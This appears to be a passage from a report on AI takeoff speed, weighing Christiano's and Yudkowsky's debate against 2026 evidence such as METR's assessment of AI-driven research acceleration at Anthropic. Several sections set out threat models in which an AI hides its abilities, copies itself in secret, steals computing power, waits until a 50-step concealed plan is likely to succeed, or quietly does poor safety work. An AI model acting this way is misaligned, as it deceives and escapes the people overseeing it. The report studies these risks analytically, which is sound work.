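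All of this depends on a period in which AI is good enough to help but not yet good enough to take over. A comment accompanying *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress might be gradual until then and jump past this period. If developers found a way to generate much better training data, for instance by having AI systems practise against themselves, they might find it hard to stop at an AI that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people. People would then lose the helpers they were counting on, after years in which the gradual view had looked correct.

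### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Six years after the interview, Shah was the first author of Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities won't make large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase relatively gradually.

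They use an extreme case to explain why they need the assumption. If AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, it seems very likely to them that they would have failed to foresee some major problem. Their evidence against such a jump is that AI progress so far does not appear to be that discontinuous. This is reasonable evidence about the next system if developers keep building AI in broadly the same way, but it is weaker evidence about a system built with a new method, which might not follow the past pattern.

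Shah and colleagues conclude that developers can test their safety methods as AI improves, and so detect flawed assumptions that only show up at higher capability. They also conclude that the methods don't have to withstand arbitrarily capable AI. Developers can prepare for what might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later.

A safety technique that works for the next two generations of AI but would fail against a superintelligence is therefore still worth having, provided that developers can tell when it is about to stop working and have a replacement ready. Shah and colleagues note that some other approaches could offer more general theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time, and they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. Their plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range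 of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for future work.

The paper doesn't assume that training will always produce an aligned model. As a second line of defence, it proposes treating the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can access. These measures are much more likely to work against a system slightly above the danger threshold than against one far beyond it. The paper acknowledges that supervision gets harder as the gap between the AI and its overseer widens, so it proposes using AI to help supervise.

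The assumption concerns general capability, so a sudden improvement in one field, such as hacking, would not contradict it. A large jump in capability after somebody suddenly used a thousand times more computing power would not contradict it either, because the inputs would have jumped as well. The assumption also allows takeoff to be both continuous and fast. Shah and colleagues find an intelligence explosion plausible. People would then have very little time to react, so they may hand more of the safety work to AI.

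### What the gradual view doesn't promise

Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, and he thought that people could lose control even in a gradual one. In the 2018 essay, he wrote that a slow takeoff would give people some time to experiment with safety and policymakers time to respond, but only a few years, and that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance." In a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

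The points of agreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* describe how it could go wrong. Companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. Over a few years, AI could go from doing a tiny fraction of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it. There may never be a clear alarm that everybody recognises, and even if people agreed about the danger, they might respond unproductively. After this gradual buildup, AI systems could permanently take power in an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for people to resist.

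Giving AI control of weapons might bring a coup forward, but Christiano doesn't think keeping AI out of the armed forces would delay one by much. He puts the difference between a world where AI only does research and one with "killer robots everywhere" at less than a year.

Gradual progress can also make safety harder in one respect. If a single developer is far ahead, its aligned AI mainly has to deal with people, but when many developers have systems of similar strength, an aligned system may have to stay safe while competing with misaligned ones already in use. Any safety measure that makes the aligned system slower or more expensive is then a handicap.

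Correction also depends on institutions that can act on a warning, and Christiano became less confident in them. In 2019 he thought humanity was about as likely as not to rise to the challenge of a new problem with very large stakes. By 2022, after watching the response to Covid, he thought it less likely.

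## The case that the first dangerous system will already be far superhuman

Christiano's hopes for correction depend on people encountering a weak misaligned AI before a strong one. Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems will come first, but he thinks some may come only hours before the strong one and the others will do too little in the world to teach people much. He expects a misaligned AI to be far beyond human ability by the time it does visible, large-scale harm.

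Yudkowsky made most of this case in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the debate over Christiano's essay. The two continued the debate a week later in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought that models like GPT-3 were already essentially AGI technology, which developers could steadily scale up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, it would probably take people by surprise and quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

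### Nearly the same technology, a fraction of the effect

Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one and have almost as much impact. Yudkowsky accepts that the worse AI will come first but sees no reason to expect its impact to be almost as large. He argues that an AI that uses 19 of the 20 necessary insights needn't have 95% of the final system's intelligence, and that a system with 95% of the technology needn't have even 10% of the effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of our effect on the planet. He also asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

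The Amazon example is the weaker of the two. A small early lead can win most of a market, so Amazon's value may tell us more about competition than about ability. (Competition between AI systems could work the same way, though.)

Yudkowsky's physical example is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one, so one neutron becomes about kⁿ neutrons after n generations. After ten thousand generations, a million neutrons become about 45 if k is 0.999 and about 22 billion if k is 1.001.

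Yudkowsky says the reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, so nothing about it had to change suddenly. He thinks people can nearly always find some quantity that changed smoothly, but that smooth change in one quantity doesn't protect them from an abrupt result. After an AI catastrophe, a historian could likewise list the earlier systems that led up to it, each only slightly different from the last.

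The reactor also shows how people might see a threshold coming. If k is below 1 and a steady source supplies neutrons, each one supplied leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. People counting neutrons would see the total climb while the reactor still produced almost no useful power. The Chicago team did count them, and had control rods ready. For AI, the equivalent might be measuring how much AI speeds up AI research.

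A reactor at 1.001 is only just past its threshold, so the example shows how a small step in capability could have a huge effect, but not that the first dangerous system will be far superhuman. That would require either one step that carries AI well past the danger threshold, or a great deal of improvement before anybody can respond.

Christiano replied that earlier systems will have been able to do practically the same thing as any world-ending prototype. He asked for examples of technologies, other than nuclear weapons, that had such a discontinuous impact. In his view, inventions usually start out poor, and by the time they are good enough to matter they have become industries, where progress is more predictable. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it was important. Even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for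 about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

Yudkowsky thinks important technologies often begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field. The field may be spending heavily while hardly anybody works on the part that turns out to matter, so one group could spend $1 billion on the path to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. His example from AI is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a top professional Go player in 2016. Companies were investing billions in better software at the time, but no comparable team was trying to build a system like it.

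Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how big a jump AlphaGo was. Christiano said that Go programs had improved by about one stone, a unit of handicap, per year from 1980 to 2015. He first guessed that AlphaZero, a stronger successor, was about six years ahead of that trend, then revised his estimate to about ten after rechecking the figures. Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen to measure in stones after the fact to make the result look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

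Christiano attributes the jump to how little anyone had invested in Go before a large laboratory took it up. He expects people to have invested trillions of dollars in AI before it can transform the world, which should leave fewer easy improvements to find. His view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. They therefore disagree partly about how much will have been invested beforehand, and both would expect larger steps if developers had neglected the approach that turns out to matter.

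### What the human case shows

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are. Yudkowsky thinks we can still learn something about intelligence from the example. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so it can't have added very many to turn an ape into a human. Yet a brain that evolution selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans could also master the physics and metallurgy needed for a nuclear plant. He concludes that there must be designs from which a small change opens up a great many abilities at once. Developers could find one of these by accident, even while aiming for steady gains in usefulness.

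He accepts that AI might become broadly capable by a smoother route. GPT-3 could cover many subjects, without much depth, because it had memorised shallow patterns from an enormous amount of text. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, a later conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he counted this as some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo similarly observes that AI has solved several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less generality than people expected it to need. If hacking or biological research turns out to be like chess in this respect, the first dangerous system could be quite narrow.

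Cotra asked what would change if humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. Yudkowsky said that would be a pretty different world, and that he would find intelligence less scary if evolution had only kept adding more of the same, with predictable returns.

Christiano thought the difference was mostly size, or changes that usually accompany it. He noted that chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever, and that the brains of primates and birds had been growing unusually fast long before humans appeared. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. He added that large dinosaurs could have supported extra brainpower more easily than apes, so if size were enough, they should have become intelligent first. He concluded that primates must have had better algorithms.

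Cotra pointed out that this was an argument that algorithms had improved since the dinosaurs, not that there had been a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model didn't require such an innovation. He thought that 95% of what set hominids apart from dinosaurs should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

If chimpanzees already had most of the machinery, the disagreement narrows to how steeply ability rises as a brain with that machinery gets bigger. Evolution took millions of years to enlarge the human brain, but Yudkowsky notes that developers could make a working AI a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips. Christiano agrees that size matters a lot but expects developers to be able to predict the gains by extrapolating from smaller models.

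Ngo returned to the evolution argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* to critique Christiano's reply. Doing so moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments were speculative and covered a small part of the relevant considerations. He also thought that settling the debate would make little difference to safety work, since even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. That may be true for choosing research topics, but it seems less true for correcting misaligned systems, because an extra year with a weak one could give people a chance to repair it that they wouldn't get in a week.

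### Why weaker systems might change little

Christiano expects people to have seen AI transform much of the economy before it becomes powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow adoption could keep the economic change from coming first. In his example, a car that can drive itself in 99% of situations has almost no economic value unless somebody builds a city around it, and governments make it hard to build cities. A company might develop the technology for a fully self-driving car and end the world with it a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

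He thinks slightly clever inventions mostly have little economic effect, and that inventions succeed only when they are clever enough to get around the rules. An improved version of the digital currency e-gold would have been useless because e-gold was already illegal, whereas Bitcoin avoided regulation for long enough to grow. Similarly, the first AI with a large effect on the world might be one that no longer needs anyone's permission.

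Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. They said housing and healthcare are slow to change, but AI could first transform factories, solar panels, semiconductors and data centres. Cotra noted that Google was already using machine learning to share work among its AI chips, and that programmers were starting to use OpenAI's Codex for routine code. Yudkowsky thought the gains from the chip example would soon reach their limit, but he took Codex more seriously. He conceded that if AI greatly improved the whole process of making chips, with no human bottleneck, those improvements would be a bigger part of a foom than he usually imagined.

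Regulation seems more likely to keep weaker systems from the public than from their developers, who could still study an AI they weren't allowed to sell. So slow adoption could lengthen the response lag, because governments and other companies would have seen less, but it wouldn't make the steps between systems larger.

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find predictions on which they disagreed, partly because Yudkowsky claimed to know little about the years before the end. But each named some signs that would favour the other's view. Yudkowsky said that spending of more than $50 billion on individual AGI projects would look a little like Christiano's world. He guessed that spending of $10 trillion would be about 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI looked very smart but added little value, or if Google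 ran a giant project to automate itself without much effect on the wider economy.

### When AI improves AI

Yudkowsky's third objection to Christiano's basic argument concerns AI that works on AI. He imagines a system that helps with a dozen experiments inside DeepMind. Its developers let the next version improve itself. They are excited by the results and give it ten times as much computing time, and it produces a much more general AI. This AI works out that it should hide its abilities from people and builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. The copy steals computing power until it becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky stresses that this is only one possibility and that his view doesn't depend on the details.

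Christiano thinks AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that the gap between the two could be a month or even an hour. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on evolution's timescale.

Christiano expects AI to take over AI research once it can do the research about as fast as people can, so he sees no reason for AI to begin by doubling in capability every ten seconds. If some measure of AI progress now doubles every year, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Yudkowsky doubts that there is a meaningful scale on which to measure such doublings.

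Even with these figures, growth becomes steep fairly soon. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take less than a year, and every doubling after the second happens in the final three months. Real limits would interrupt this pattern at some point, but the total doesn't depend on any sudden jump.

Christiano also suggested asking how long a given AI would take to foom without human help. He guessed that this time might halve every year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so an AI that could foom in two hours would appear about 13 years after one that needed two years, long after the slower AI would have finished.

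On these assumptions, the fastest route is to wait about six months for an AI that takes 17 months to foom, because waiting any longer adds more time than it saves. If the first AI to foom takes 17 months, a three-month response uses only about a sixth of that time, whereas people would have no chance to respond to one that takes two hours.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI that takes two years to foom may not come much earlier than one that takes two hours. Cotra noted that a weak enough AI would never foom, however long it ran, so the time required must at some point fall from infinity to a finite number. In her framing, Yudkowsky expects the first finite number to be fairly small, whereas Christiano expects it to be large and to come down gradually. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

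Yudkowsky isn't committed to the two-hour version. Cotra recalled him saying that AI might take a couple of years to go from below human ability to above it if progress resembled the scaling of AlphaGo. Christiano thinks a very sudden takeoff is likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day change their minds. A badly designed pause could have that effect.

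### A system that waits

Suppose an AI can hide most, but not all, of what its actions mean from its operators. Yudkowsky expects it to do nothing, because it could get caught, until it is very sure it can hide everything. Its behaviour would then change suddenly, even if its ability to conceal things had improved gradually, perhaps over a couple of hours.

Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and the AI has the same independent chance of hiding each one. If that chance is 95%, the AI completes the plan unnoticed about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to about 61%, and at 99.9% to about 95%. An AI that would lose everything if caught might not try the plan at 95% per step but might well try it at 99.9%.

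A weaker AI may come first that only partly understands its situation and avoids some behaviour its operators would object to. Yudkowsky expects the operators to be pleased and conclude that it is a good AI. Even if they recognised the danger and stopped, he thinks they couldn't fix it and somebody else would go ahead anyway.

His argument is more about when people notice a dangerous system than about how capable the first one is. Under this report's definitions, an AI that could do serious harm but decides to wait is already the first dangerous system, and it may be only slightly above the danger threshold. But the first one people have to fight could be much more capable, because it improved while waiting or because its developer built better versions with the same aims. The wait then counts as part of the response lag.

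Christiano later answered that training selects against AI that holds back, but this argument applies better to an AI hiding its abilities than to one hiding its aims. Experiments can partly settle whether real systems would wait, and an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon would have less reason to wait.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, gave another version of this view, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expects AI to reach a point where its capabilities start to work well across many new fields, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it fails to carry over. He thinks this will happen because an AI's false beliefs about engineering get corrected when its machines don't work, while nothing similar corrects its goals if they are wrong.

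Soares also relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception once they were capable enough. Pope rejects human evolution as evidence that AI training will produce a similar leap, partly because our ancestors had to build up their shared knowledge over many generations, whereas language models start by learning from a large part of it. AI may therefore have already made any sudden gain that comes from access to that knowledge.

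A sharp left turn well above the danger threshold could produce a large overshoot even if developers built AI in small steps. People would have practised on systems without the fault they needed to find. The argument depends heavily on good behaviour failing to carry over to more capable systems, which is separate from any claim about the speed of progress.

### Whether the argument needs a leap

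Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems without really understanding them, that training gives these systems goals nobody chose, and that a superintelligence with such goals would kill everyone. Developers can only test their safety methods on AI too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time on an AI strong enough to do so.

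Clara Collier, in *Asterisk*, and the philosopher William MacAskill were among the reviewers who thought the argument depended on a sudden leap in capability. If AI improves gradually, people can study systems that are nearly as strong as the first one able to take over, so that system shouldn't be much of a surprise. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their argument needs a leap. They say that even with gradual progress, some AI will be the first that could take over if it tried, and no earlier test can show for certain how an AI will behave once it has that option. Sable, the AI in their book's fictional scenario, is still well short of superintelligence when it escapes.

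They seem right that there will be a first real test, but the size of the step in capability affects how difficult that test is. If takeover becomes possible at 100 on some scale, an AI at 98 should be a fairly good guide to one at 101, unless its behaviour depends on whether it can win, but people may learn very little from an AI at 40 about one at 140. The book's argument therefore doesn't require the first dangerous system to be far superhuman, but if it isn't, the argument needs a stronger reason to think that fixes that work on one AI won't work on the next.

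Yudkowsky had already taken this position in 2021. He considered a world where fairly crude AI doubled economic output in a four-year period before anyone built AGI, and said everyone would still die. He said the same of a world where AGI came from many small innovations in a crowded, well-funded field. In his view, a slower takeoff doesn't solve alignment, and if one careful group holds back, another will build the dangerous system.

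Christiano likewise told Yudkowsky that the basic reason to worry about alignment was "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", because it is easy to create new competitors with different goals and takes a deliberate effort not to. He thought a fast takeoff mainly makes it more useful to prepare in advance. Even without one, he saw perhaps a 50% chance that he would eventually look at the state of alignment and think, "oh no this is bad".

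## The case that progress can be smooth and still too fast to correct

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their debate on whether AI capability would jump suddenly. Supporters of a third position agree with Christiano that capability rises smoothly with research effort, but they expect AI to supply more and more of that effort, until years of ordinary progress take only months. Developers would still build all the intermediate systems that Christiano wants people to learn from, but they would have only a week or two with each before the next arrived.

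In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez explains the worry that as each model does more of the work on its successor, the successor arrives sooner and people have less time to check a model before it helps build the next one. While people are still checking a model, it is already doing the research. If it is misaligned, it could pass its aims on to its successor or quietly do poor safety work.

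### When the loop sustains itself

AI that helps with AI research speeds up progress, but progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

Suppose that the supply of chips is fixed and only the software improves. Let r be the number of times the software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. One more doubling of quality then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per day, each doubling takes

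2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30 months | 160 months |
| 1 | the same | 15 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 12 months | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8.4 months | 9.9 months |

When r is 2, the last five doublings take about a month and a half in total, although none of them is bigger than the first. Some limit would eventually stop this, but the table shows how a smooth process can get ahead of anyone who works at a fixed speed. When r is 0.7, AI still does all the research, but progress slows down.

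Software that is twice as good may not do twice as much research, because people may still have to do part of the work or the AI may have to wait for chips to run its experiments. If doubling the software's quality multiplies the pace of research by only 2^a, the loop sustains itself when a × r is greater than 1. When a is 0.5, each doubling raises the pace of research by about 41%, and r has to be above 2. Much of the disagreement about this kind of takeoff is about a and r, which are both hard to measure.

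Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff includes a broader version of the loop. As AI takes over tasks in hardware and software research, developers get more effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. The tasks that only people can do slow this process.

In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research organisation Forethought, considered the case where only software improves. A chip factory takes years to build, whereas a developer can start using a better training method almost at once, so software could drive a much faster takeoff. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated how much progress would speed up once AI could do all AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would be. Three years at the recent pace is roughly the gap between GPT-4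 and GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index. Such a takeoff would be much slower than Yudkowsky's two hours, but that much progress would still be a lot for a regulator to deal with in one year.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has a model that follows the loop from today's coding assistants onwards and predicts when AI will reach several milestones. The earliest is Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

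In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe huge weaknesses in their group's original method, which used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards. They now prefer to use "coding uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate how long the uplift minus one takes to double, then extrapolate. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the uplift minus one is 0.5. One doubling makes them 2 times as fast, and the next makes them 3 times as fast.

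Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running, an ability the group calls "research taste". An AI with enough research taste could be a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning that a company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group's later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually every task.

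*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario put in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But their forecasts were already moving earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

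### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on AI companies' own statements to judge whether the loop had started. That month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent 12 August to 29 October at the company, where they studied internal benchmark scores, computing use and surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

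METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. It relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

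That interval doesn't cover every choice METR could have made in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, some of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

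Something other than AI doing research could also quicken the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in April of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, a new method that can raise the pace without AI doing the research. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

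METR's data also suggest a faster pace rather than a single jump. METR saw scores for three unreleased models, and with those included, the trend line looks steeper throughout. Anthropic finished training the three models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The newsletter writer thezvi notes that, going only by released models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off step and that progress otherwise continued as before. Three models are a small sample, but people outside the company couldn't have seen the change from the released models alone.

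They also can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but the public still has to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

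Anthropic has committed to take specific security and monitoring measures by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains. In August the company said its models hadn't reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out 16 weeks after that date. The threshold concerns the speed of research, not misalignment, so crossing it wouldn't mean that anything had gone wrong. Still, if progress is accelerating, 16 weeks is a long time to be unsure whether the models had crossed it, and Anthropic had chosen the threshold and held all the data.

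### The forecasts that followed

Five days later, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives about the same answer. This would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because employees' work is only one driver of progress.

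All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been around 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
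| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain the loop | sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

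The six dates are fairly close together, but they aren't independent. Several depend on Anthropic's measurements or its staff's beliefs about their own productivity, so one mistake there could shift several dates at once.

The February date is also odd. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. The group now bases its forecast on the small share of that version's runs that match METR's finding. When a model gives such a low probability to something that then happens, the model itself may well be wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered this possibility but couldn't reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 gives a later date, because it rules out some of the steepest growth.

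Some other forecasters who take the METR report seriously disagree with them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. Thezvi also argues that people should have expected much of this from what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

### What could slow the loop

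A doubled pace isn't enough to show that the feedback loops in AI development can sustain themselves. Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that these loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's findings are compatible with that. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and McCandlish reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

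The difference between individual and company-wide speed shows why this matters. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. But suppose they were right about the work that AI helps with, that this work makes up a share f of all research, and that the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up would be

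1 / (1 − f + f/12)

which equals 2 when f is about 55%. Even if AI then did that 55% instantly, the speed-up would rise only to 2.2. To go much further, AI would have to take over the remaining 45%, such as choosing experiments or waiting for their results.

Chips may be the hardest part to speed up. An AI can propose a thousand experiments in a day, but a company can run only as many as it has chips for, and large training runs take weeks. In the loop condition, scarce chips reduce a. Better software can partly make up for this by getting more out of each experiment. METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, and computing for training and experiments, and found no evidence that any would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its understanding of the limits had changed several times during the assessment. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the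 analysis of the bottlenecks.

Benchmark progress may also overstate how much research AI can take over. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released comparable detail.

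Naam and METR could both be right if AI is improving quickly at tasks with a clear measure of success and slowly at everything else. That would weaken the loop, because a lot of research has no such measure. It would be less reassuring for safety, because success is much easier to measure in finding a working software exploit than in working out an AI's real goals. The same AI could then speed up the development of dangerous abilities much more than the work of correcting them.

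Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes the case that experiments limit how much intelligence can achieve. In Luuk's model, an agent chooses ideas to test, and every test takes the same time however clever the agent is. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share p of the ideas would work, its chance of choosing one that does is

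β + (1 − β) × p

An agent with β of 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one with β of 0.1. If half of all ideas work, it is only 1.7 times as fast, because even random guesses often succeed. If one in a hundred works, it is 8.3 times as fast. Intelligence gives the biggest advantage on problems where good ideas are rare, but those problems also take the longest.

Luuk's simulations also vary how long a test takes. Even an agent that always picks the best idea needed 902 units of time to make every possible discovery when tests were slow, as in the physical world, but only 9.4 when they were fast, as in software. Requiring authorisation for some steps slowed the most intelligent agents most, because they lost little time to anything else. In the digital setting, this requirement cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

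These limits follow partly from how Luuk defines intelligence. A better researcher might also design a quicker test, or learn more from a failed one. Luuk concedes that purely digital fields largely avoid the bottleneck, and most AI research is digital, as is hacking. The need for physical testing would therefore do more to delay a misaligned AI that wanted to build nanotechnology than to stop AI from becoming very capable.

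### Testing the predictions of 2018 and 2021

If the new forecasts are right, Christiano's prediction that world output will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling looks unlikely to hold. Suppose output grows by 3% a year until the end of 2026. To complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2027, it would have to grow by 83% in 2027. To complete one by the end of 2028, it would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 could easily lead to superintelligence before the end of 2028.

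Christiano's prediction could still come true as worded. After superintelligence arrives, it might take years to build enough factories and power stations for output to double in a single year, and the economy might complete a four-year doubling in the meantime. Measured by output, this would count as a slow takeoff, but the four-year doubling would come too late to give anybody the early experience he hoped for.

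Economic output can be a poor measure of AI capability even if capability rises smoothly, because output tracks capability only if people have time to put each system to use. If a company takes a year to adopt a new system, and developers make several years' worth of progress in that time, most of the intermediate systems will hardly affect the economy. Some may never leave the developer.

This would confirm Yudkowsky's expectation that no economic boom would give warning, although a fast enough loop would have the same result even with very little regulation. An AI company that automated its own research while world growth stayed near 3% would also closely resemble the giant automation project at Google that Christiano said in 2021 would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

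If AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, it has been mediocre at improving AI for at least half a year. That supports Christiano's expectation that AI would be mediocre at this work before it was great at it, rather than Yudkowsky's claim that it could go from mediocre to great in a month or even an hour. Slow economic growth also doesn't show that AGI depends on an insight that one small group discovers, or that the first dangerous system will be far superhuman. The size of the steps between systems is separate evidence about how capable that system will be.

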